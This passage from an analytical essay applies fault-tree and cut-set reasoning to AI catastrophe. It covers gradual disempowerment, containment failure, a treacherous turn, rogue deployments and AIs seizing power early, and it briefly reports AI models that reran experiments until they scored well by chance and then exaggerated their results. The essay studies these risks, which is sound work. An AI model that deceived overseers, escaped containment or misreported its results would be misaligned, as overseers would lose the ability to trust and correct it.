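The same harms occur in every row, so a list of events couldn't show which societies are doomed or how to save them. In the middle row, cutting the new damage from 2 points a year to 1 would make the total level off at 50, preventing collapse without eliminating any of the harms.

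An analyst could still draw a fault tree with "damage passes 60" as its only basic event. The tree would have a first-order cut set, but only because it merges the whole process into one event. The event "a misaligned system gains a decisive strategic advantage" merges the defeat of every safeguard in much the same way.

Whether real societies have such thresholds is uncertain. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a tiny disturbance causes a large change. According to *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026), only a powerful shock can push a resilient system past such a point, but gradual changes such as growing inequality can erode its resilience. Evidence from nature is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of tipping points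 in ecosystems rely on models, and that a large analysis of field data rarely detected thresholds and more often found gradual change.

If societies are similar, accumulating harms would make life steadily worse instead of causing a sudden collapse, and people would have more warning. This is somewhat reassuring about the MISTER scenario, but less so if the gradual change is itself the catastrophe.

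### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe without a trigger or a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do. Voting and consumer choice help too, but this dependence has always reinforced them.

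AI could remove society's dependence on people through a series of decisions that are each sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A country that keeps humans in charge of its defence worries about a rival that has automated. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. This could happen without anyone wanting the overall result, because anyone who refuses to automate falls behind competitors who do.

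A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that depend on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens. If AI also runs the police and the army, there are no officers to refuse an order, and the state may be able to stop a protest before it begins.

In the milder version of gradual loss of control, people are rich and comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Either could meet the definition of existential catastrophe if the loss of control were permanent.

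Harm could accumulate into a catastrophe without any safeguard failing conspicuously. This could happen even if every AI system were perfectly aligned and did exactly what its owner asked, whereas the single-system argument centres on a misaligned superintelligence.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that any one of the economy, the state and culture could save us by correcting the other two if they stopped serving people, because influence between the three works in both directions. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Drawing the process as three failures under an AND gate would wrongly suggest, on their view, that keeping one of the three working is enough. Even a successful correction may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no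 longer depends on them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early evidence on a smaller scale. It studies chatbot use that distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI had the same problem but still outcompeted people working alone, a growing share of important work would reflect values that people don't hold. This is only a possible link to the larger scenario, and nobody has observed it happening to a society.

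*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better and even give people more effective control over their situation. This is a fair point about delegation that people can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about irreversible delegation, and a government that no longer needs its citizens might not let them take decisions back from AI.

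### Whether people would notice and correct course

The most natural objection is that slow harms give people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that makes them better. In the model above, they would be including a but leaving out r. People threatened by new machines have usually fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that expecting advanced AI may lead people to act in ways that prevent it, and that Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to all follow the same path.

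The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. The historical examples also show only that people resist, not that they succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that humanity's record of escaping technological traps may make us overconfident. Resistance might also turn violent, which could add to the damage. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness than against the danger itself.

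Kulveit and colleagues reply more specifically that AI weakens the means of correction. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers change sides. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues similarly that institutions will come to see human judgment as a slow and expensive bottleneck and remove it, after which nobody can effectively contest their decisions. Suppose that damage in the safe row of the table has levelled off at 40 and the repair rate then falls from 10% to 7%. Damage would rise again and pass 60 about twenty years later, although AI was doing no more new harm each year than before. If this reply is right, correction has to come early, while institutions still need people.

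People can correct a problem early only if they see it, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains why they may not. In a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, she calls this kind of risk "aggregative" and compares it to a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation allowed banks to hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so early failures did little harm and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed robust until it had too little cash left to absorb a shock. When AI risk accumulates in this way, an accident that frightens people into banning dangerous AI is thus less likely, because the damage stays hidden as long as the system can absorb it.

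Vredenburgh also points out that caution is hard to apply one decision at a time. Each new use of AI adds very little risk and may bring benefits, so even a careful regulator might approve it. Only someone who considers all the decisions together would see the danger. Cappelen and colleagues count AI ceasing to improve as one way to survive, but that would not be enough here, since the harm comes from the widespread use of systems that already exist.

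Experience with social media suggests that accumulating harm can be hard to see. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a feed can contain only acceptable posts and still keep someone's view of the world narrow for years. In one study they cite, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. A chatbot could likewise reassure a user after every quarrel that other people can't be trusted, without giving any single answer that a reviewer would reject.

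Such harms are also difficult to attribute, because chatbot use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. In a four-week experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, heavier users did worse, but the kinds of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference. Li and colleagues conclude that safety tests should follow people over time. They don't claim that these harms are as severe as existential ones. Their paper supports the claim that people could overlook slow damage, but it doesn't establish how bad that damage would get.

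Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share their findings, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue, but they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that don't.

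## What explicit models of AI catastrophe say about order and probability

A takeover by one superintelligence is easier to draw as a fault tree than a slow decline is. Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for such a takeover, called ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They later added probabilities to it with a colleague, and other researchers have built models with a different structure. The number of failures in these models has surprisingly little to do with the estimated risk.

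### Six conditions under AND gates

ASI-PATH describes a single route. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It takes off, meaning that it produces a series of ever more intelligent successors, until one of them is superintelligent and has a decisive strategic advantage. That system then uses its advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum give six conditions for this, all of them necessary:

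- P: it is possible to reach superintelligence through a takeoff.
- S: somebody creates a seed AI.
- C: containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- H: humans fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- A: the AI does not make its own goals safe.
- D: nobody deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The top event is therefore

T = P · S · C · H · A · D

which has one minimal cut set, of order six. Only C, H and D are failures of a safeguard. P is a fact about technology, S is something developers might do on purpose, and A is the absence of a stroke of luck.

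The order also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum provisionally assume that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage is not in itself a catastrophe, because it might use its power well. Someone who counts any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe would disagree. On that view, if control is permanently lost once containment fails, H, A and D no longer matter, and the top event is P · S · C, which has order three.

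### One layer further down

Containment has two parts in ASI-PATH. Takeoff limits stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment stops one that already is from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or setting other AIs to restrain it. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" superintelligence containment fails, but then explain that an AI gains the advantage if it becomes superintelligent "and" nobody contains it. If L is the failure of takeoff limits and K the failure of superintelligence containment, then containment failure, C, is L + K (an OR gate) under the first statement and L · K (an AND gate) under the second.

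With the OR gate, the tree has two cut sets of order six, {P, S, L, H, A, D} and {P, S, K, H, A, D}. With the AND gate, it has one cut set of order seven. The order differs by only one, but if L and K are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability that containment fails is 0.75 under the OR gate and 0.25 under the AND gate.

The AND gate fits the rest of the paper better. Barrett and Baum define containment as anything that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If an AI became superintelligent but stayed locked up, the limits on its takeoff would have failed but its containment would have held.

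Barrett and Baum are more open about their uncertainty when they break down H, the failure to make the AI's goals safe. Before launch, developers could give the AI safe goals, stable goals, openness to later correction, and anything else that might help. They could also take measures during the takeoff. Barrett and Baum don't know which of these measures are necessary, so they label two of the gates "AND/OR?". An AI with safe goals at launch may need no further attention. But safe goals may be useless if they change during the takeoff, and people can correct an AI during the takeoff only if developers built it to accept correction.

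The table shows what each combination of gates would mean. Here w, x, y and z stand for the failure of each of the four built-in measures, and t stands for the failure of measures during takeoff. Each failure has a 0.5 chance, independent of the others.

| Built-in measures needed | Stages that have to succeed | Minimal cut sets of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Either | {w, x, y, z, t} | 0.03 |
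| All four | Either | {w, t}, {x, t}, {y, t}, {z, t} | 0.47 |
| Any one | Both | {t}, {w, x, y, z} | 0.53 |
| All four | Both | {w}, {x}, {y}, {z}, {t} | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. If all four rows were equally likely, the average probability of H would be 0.5, but there would still be a real possibility that the correct figure is close to 0 or close to 1.

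They also break down H, which is a single condition in the six-condition tree, by method. Developers might prove mathematically before launch that the AI's goals will stay safe, train it with reward and punishment as it takes off, or try something else. Each method can fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during the takeoff, so each method has ten ways to fail. If one successful method would be enough, H requires all three to fail, which gives it 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cut sets of three failures each.

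### Bostrom's numbers and Goertzel's

Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of ASI-PATH. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, added some in order to compare Bostrom with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticized Bostrom's book. They set P, S and D to 1 for convenience, because the disagreement they were studying did not concern them. That left three conditions:

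- Containment (C). Bostrom expects a treacherous turn, while Goertzel expects what Baum and colleagues call a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it is able to deceive anyone. Goertzel argues that a web of lies soon gets complicated, and that an AI below human level would have to keep it up in front of people who are smarter and in charge. The AI would probably misbehave before it had learned that people object to the behavior and how to hide it.
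- Goals that humans give the AI (H). Bostrom argues that it is easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but AI systems are getting better at learning complex things.
- Goals that the AI gives itself (A). Bostrom expects an AI to preserve its goals, while Goertzel thinks that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He admits that these could be abstract enough to allow things that people would find abhorrent.

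Baum and colleagues then estimated the probability of each failure if Bostrom is right and if Goertzel is. Neither man supplied these numbers.

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

The ratios multiply, so the table shows where the fivefold difference comes from. The dispute over the treacherous turn contributes the least. Baum and colleagues allowed it a difference of only 0.1 because containment also depends on other factors, such as takeoff speed.

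They calculated their own figure, about 0.25, by weighting the two sides on each question. They gave Bostrom a weight of 0.9 on whether an AI would keep its goals, and Goertzel 0.7 on how hard it is to teach human values. They also gave the sordid stumble a weight of 0.9, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognize faces but were far from able to outwit people with lies. That reason is out of date, because AI systems now deceive people in some tests. Researchers do catch them, which seems to support Goertzel, but researchers would not know about any deception they had missed.

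Weighting Bostrom and Goertzel equally on every question gives a risk of 0.26. This assumes that being right about one question doesn't make either of them more likely to be right about the others. If instead one of them were right about everything, with an even chance of it being either, the risk would be the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31.

Baum and colleagues attach caveats to all these figures. They gave no justification for setting P, S and D to 1. They thought P and D were probably close to 1 but were much less sure about S, and if S is lower, 0.25 is too high. They made the other estimates with little effort and say that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The result also depends on which AI people build and how carefully they build it. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be mistaken, in which case the risk could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

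The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also stop an AI from learning human values, because it would have less contact with people. Suppose it lowers C by 0.1 and raises H by 0.1. With Bostrom's numbers, the risk falls from 0.51 to about 0.48 (0.5 × 1 × 0.95), even though people are now certain to fail at making the AI's goals safe. With Goertzel's, it stays at 0.10 (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). These results fit what the two men recommend. Bostrom has suggested physically isolating the scientists on an international project, while Goertzel prefers an open project in which the AI has plenty of contact with human minds.

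### From order six to order one

The claim that one misaligned superintelligence is enough for catastrophe is consistent with a tree with six conditions, because it assumes that five of them already hold. In the table, each row adds one condition to those assumed in the row above, and the last two columns give the probability of the remaining cut set.

| Newly granted | Reason for granting it | Cut set that remains | Bostrom's numbers | Goertzel's numbers |
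|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | {P, S, C, H, A, D} | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| P | Nothing in nature rules out superintelligence | {S, C, H, A, D} | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| S | Developers want to build it | {C, H, A, D} | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| D | Nobody could threaten an AI that can dominate the world | {C, H, A} | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| A | An AI has reason to keep the goals it has | {C, H} | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| C | A superintelligence would defeat any containment | {H} | 0.90 | 0.40 |

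The first three steps cut the order in half without changing the risk, because the calculation already treated P, S and D as certain.

The last two steps do raise the probability, because they rule out something that might have prevented catastrophe. Goertzel's 0.40 is the risk he would estimate if he gave up both his hope that AIs converge on good values and his confidence in containment. Even at that figure, his cut set of order one is less likely than Bostrom's cut set of order six.

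Some of these steps are easier to accept than others. P and S are part of the scenario that people worried about superintelligence already discuss. D and A are claims about how a superintelligence would behave, and Bostrom argues for each. C, the failure of a safeguard, follows from the other conditions if the pessimists are right that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat any containment. But if containment would have a fair chance, the cut set can't be reduced beyond {C, H}.

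Someone else could grant a different five. Leaving only S gives the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that building superintelligence is enough for catastrophe. Leaving only C gives the position of control research, which takes misalignment as a working assumption. Three people could therefore each name a different single point of failure and still agree about every gate in the tree.

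*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a researcher who modelled loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, says there is "never a single 'root cause' of a disaster". This is true of the first row of the table, but it does not refute a pessimist talking about the last row, who agrees that the other five conditions are necessary and thinks they will be met.

### Four layers of survival

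Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from survival instead of disaster. Their model has four layers of safety, and humanity survives if any one of them works:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
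- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. The tossing stops at the first heads, and humanity survives. Humanity is destroyed only if all four coins land tails. The only minimal cut set therefore has order four, and its probability is the product of the four chances of tails, each given that the earlier coins landed tails. The table gives five imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each layer works.

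| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 | 0.6561 |

All five people agree on the cut set, the failures that would together cause a catastrophe, but their estimates of the risk range from one in ten thousand to about two in three. For each layer, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of failure is nine times the strong optimist's. Over four layers, this makes the pessimist's estimate of the overall risk 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561, times as high.

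Cappelen and colleagues think each of the four layers faces its own serious problem, so having four does not reassure them. AI has progressed rapidly, and a great deal of money and talent is going into further progress. A ban would need the whole world to agree, although every country and company would gain by continuing. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human attempts to control them. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reject the strong optimist's column as too confident.

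The oversight figure in that column is especially hard to defend. It is the chance, put at 90%, that people could control extremely powerful AI after they have failed to ban or align it. Someone who arrived at 0.9 by thinking about oversight in general, without assuming those failures, would be committing the multiple-stage fallacy.

Cappelen and colleagues also show how much confidence a low estimate requires. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together would have to work at least 90% of the time in the other half of cases. (Their definition of destruction is also fairly narrow. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems that hold political power and leave people free in their private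 lives.)

This model and ASI-PATH describe much the same route. The failure of a technical plateau corresponds to P in ASI-PATH, and the failure of a cultural plateau corresponds roughly to S. Alignment fails when H and A both happen. Oversight is a form of containment, so its failure corresponds to C. ASI-PATH's deterrence condition has no clear counterpart in this model. This model therefore has order four rather than ASI-PATH's six mostly because it combines H and A and omits deterrence.

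The order also falls as conditions become certain. Someone who no longer believes in a technical plateau can drop its failure from the list of conditions, which leaves a cut set of order three. For the moderate optimist, this doubles the risk to 0.125. If a ban is hopeless too, the order falls to two and the risk rises to 0.25. The risk rises here because the moderate optimist had thought both plateaus had a real chance of working.

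As with confinement in ASI-PATH, strengthening one layer can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened into banning further research, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If better oversight works 60% of the time instead of 50%, but preventing accidents lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 37.5%, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk stays at 6.25%. They suggest that some safety work should prepare to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

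### The bow-tie model of 2026

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) has many more inputs. It uses a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree of causes on the left, the top event in the middle and a tree of consequences on the right. The top event is that humans lose control of an advanced AI by 2070. Six threats could cause this, each only if two or three barriers fail. The table gives the central estimates.

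| Threat | Probability | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Probability of the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.60, limits on computing power 0.40, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Gathering power and resources | 0.18 | Safety tests and audits 0.50, international rules 0.55, limits on computing power 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Pretending to be aligned | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
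| Permanent bad values | 0.12 | Oversight of values 0.55, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Disabling the off-switch | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, spare off-switches 0.60, limits on computing power 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access controls 0.45, international rules 0.55 | 0.025 |

Adding up the last column gives about 0.12. Each input also has a lowest and a highest plausible value. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total is 12.8%, and 90% of the totals fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

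Five of the six routes have order four, because each requires a threat and the failure of three barriers. Misuse has order three, because only two barriers have to fail. The shorter cut set matters here, because it makes misuse the second-largest contributor to the total even though it is the least likely of the six threats.

The narrow range of results is misleading. The simulation picks each value independently, so inputs that are too high are usually offset by others that are too low. But if experts are too hopeful about one barrier, they are probably too hopeful about others. Setting every input on the left side to its lowest plausible value in the model gives a risk of about 4%, and setting every one to its highest gives about 30%.

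Many of the inputs are also guesses. The 0.60 for sandboxing, for example, rests partly on games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. These games are some evidence that a guard can be persuaded, but they don't justify choosing 0.60 over 0.40 or 0.80 for a real system decades from now.

On the right side of the diagram, the preprint reports an "expected severity" of only 1.85 out of 10 and interprets this as a sign that people could usually limit the harm after losing control. This is a mistake, because the formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the probability of losing control, which is 12.8%. The score is therefore low largely because loss of control is unlikely. Dividing by that probability gives a severity of more than 14 once control is lost, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could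 all happen together.

The consequence that includes extinction and permanent disempowerment has three further barriers: emergency shutdown, isolation of the AI and international enforcement. The central estimates of their failure probabilities are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50, which bring the risk down to about 3%. The cut sets for this outcome contain six or seven events. Bostrom's numbers gave a cut set of order six a probability of 0.51, and Carlsmith's original estimate for six premises was about 5%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show that the order of a cut set isn't enough to estimate its probability.

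### What the estimates leave out

In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how far to trust models like these. They focused mainly on attackers who use AI and some forms of loss of control, but most of their doubts apply here too.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, and the workshop paper finds that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling these dependencies properly is a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and the 23 inputs on the left side of the bow-tie make 253.

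A model also includes only the routes that somebody has thought of, so the workshop's participants suspected that many estimates are lower bounds. ASI-PATH, for example, leaves out misuse and gradual disempowerment. An omitted route would add to the risk, and it might be shorter than any route in the tree, like the relay that students overlook in the pressure tank. A model can also be too pessimistic if it leaves out a safeguard that would have worked. More detail doesn't necessarily help with either problem, since every new input needs evidence, and detailed models built on poor evidence can give a false sense of accuracy.

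Nobody can check these models' results against past AI catastrophes, the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods, because there are no records of any. The models are meant to help prevent the first one. Some of their inputs are easier to test. Researchers already run experiments that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and they could compare those measurements with what a risk model assumes.

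The participants thought that agreement about priorities might matter more than accurate estimates of the total risk. Two models could give very different risks but the same ranking of safety measures. The calculations for Bostrom and Goertzel differ even on priorities, since strict confinement lowers the risk with one set of numbers and makes no difference with the other. In deciding whether to confine an AI strictly, better evidence about whether a confined AI can learn human values would help more than another estimate of the overall risk.

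The workshop paper also recommends recording every assumption with the evidence for it and revising the model when that evidence changes. In ASI-PATH, the probability of S, the creation of a seed AI, is an obvious candidate for revision. Baum and colleagues wrote in 2017 that S was by no means guaranteed, and most people would now consider it more likely. As the probability of S approaches 1, the risk rises, and analysts become more inclined to treat S as background and drop it from the tree. Dropping S shortens the cut set, but an analyst who had already raised the probability of S should not count the shorter cut set as further evidence of danger.

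## Whether one AI system could gain a decisive advantage

Failure of containment (C in ASI-PATH) is harder to take for granted than the creation of a seed AI. It requires one AI, or many copies of it, to get beyond everyone else's reach. If rival systems stay close behind, they may be able to stop it, and their failure to do so is another event in the cut set.

### Ways to get ahead

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) lists three ways a single AI could get ahead. The first is a hardware overhang, in which computers are already plentiful when the right algorithm is found. The other two are feedback loops. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware and run on it, so the next generation of hardware arrives sooner. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement makes an AI better at making the next one.

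A company's AI could also extend its lead over other companies' systems while people are still doing much of the work of developing it. If the AI makes the company's researchers more productive, they build a better AI, which helps them even more.

A system might also gain a decisive advantage by running as many copies. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and if the model has a bad goal, all the copies probably have it, so they count as one failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

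METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But keeping one going after the company notices is much harder than starting it, and any copies of the agents would need chips that somebody else owns.

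### A lower bar than world domination

An AI that destroyed civilization and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Sotala therefore introduced a weaker term, major strategic advantage, for an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that launched its plan too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

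A major advantage is much easier to gain than world domination. One dangerous skill may be enough, and the AI does not have to defeat every government and rival or rule afterwards. Several systems can also have a major advantage at the same time, which is not true of world domination. If twenty systems each had a major advantage and an independent 1% chance of using it against people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%.

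In Sotala's scenario, weak AIs might attack early because they fear stronger rivals. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing power now. In two years, an attempt would have a 50% chance of success, but the AI expects only a 10% chance of getting to try, because a stronger rival will probably have stopped it by then. Waiting gives it a 5% chance overall, so it does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Sotala adds that such an AI may not want to take over the world. It might turn against its creators only to gain enough freedom to defend itself against more powerful AIs.

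A major advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe as Sotala defines it, with at least ten million deaths, but it may not be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Let J be the event that a misaligned system uses a major advantage against people, and N the event that humanity never recovers. If J always does enough damage to meet Sotala's definition, it is a first-order cut set for that outcome. For existential catastrophe, the cut set is {J, N}, unless the attack kills everyone, in which case J is enough by itself.

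### How far ahead the leaders are

Public rankings show no developer far ahead of the others. In November 2026, the top two models on a capabilities index compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Kapoor and Narayanan, arguing against nonproliferation, noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones.

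How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. The table shows how much a three-month lag matters if the leader and the follower are progressing at the same speed.

| Pace of progress | A three-month lag, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 6 |
| Four times as fast | 12 |
| Twelve times as fast | 36 |

If both developers speed up, the follower can stay three months behind on the calendar while falling further behind in ability. The gap grows faster if only the leader speeds up. A leader who starts three months ahead and moves at twice the old pace for a year, while the follower keeps to the old pace, ends the year ahead by fifteen months of progress at the old pace.

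Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not conquer the world. However, it had few bombs at first and did not attempt conquest, while a misaligned AI might.

The rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so for a time most people could not test one of the most capable models in existence. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, before its release. Even public models are becoming harder to compare. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)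 reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic talks as if its rivals are close. It said that if one company halted development, this would only change who leads. That is evidence against a decisive lead today, though it also suggests that no company expects to slow the others down by stopping.

### Whether AI could run away with AI research

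A small lead could become a decisive one if AI took over AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes figures OpenAI published in November 2026 on how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
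| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | | 25% (August to October) |

The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and the rate on longer tasks nearly tripled. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the agents may not have improved by that much. The figures come from work inside the company, but people chose and defined the tasks, so the figures don't measure how well an agent would do if it had to choose the research itself.

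The unevenness matters because the tasks AI speeds up least limit how fast research can go overall. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and didn't help with the rest, research would take 28% as long, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to become bottlenecks, along with computing power. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

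*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI could do the whole job. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method.

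On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still couldn't fully match it, which suggests that they have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

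This is good evidence that those public models could not start an intelligence explosion alone. But the test covered only one invention, and newer models have replaced the two tested without prior knowledge. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. The test also can't reveal what an unreleased model could do, or an ability that a model deliberately hid.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers better evidence on what happens inside a company because it draws on non-public data that Anthropic shared. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

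The estimate is also very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

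A doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. The argument has several steps:

1. Better models come from more computing power and from better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
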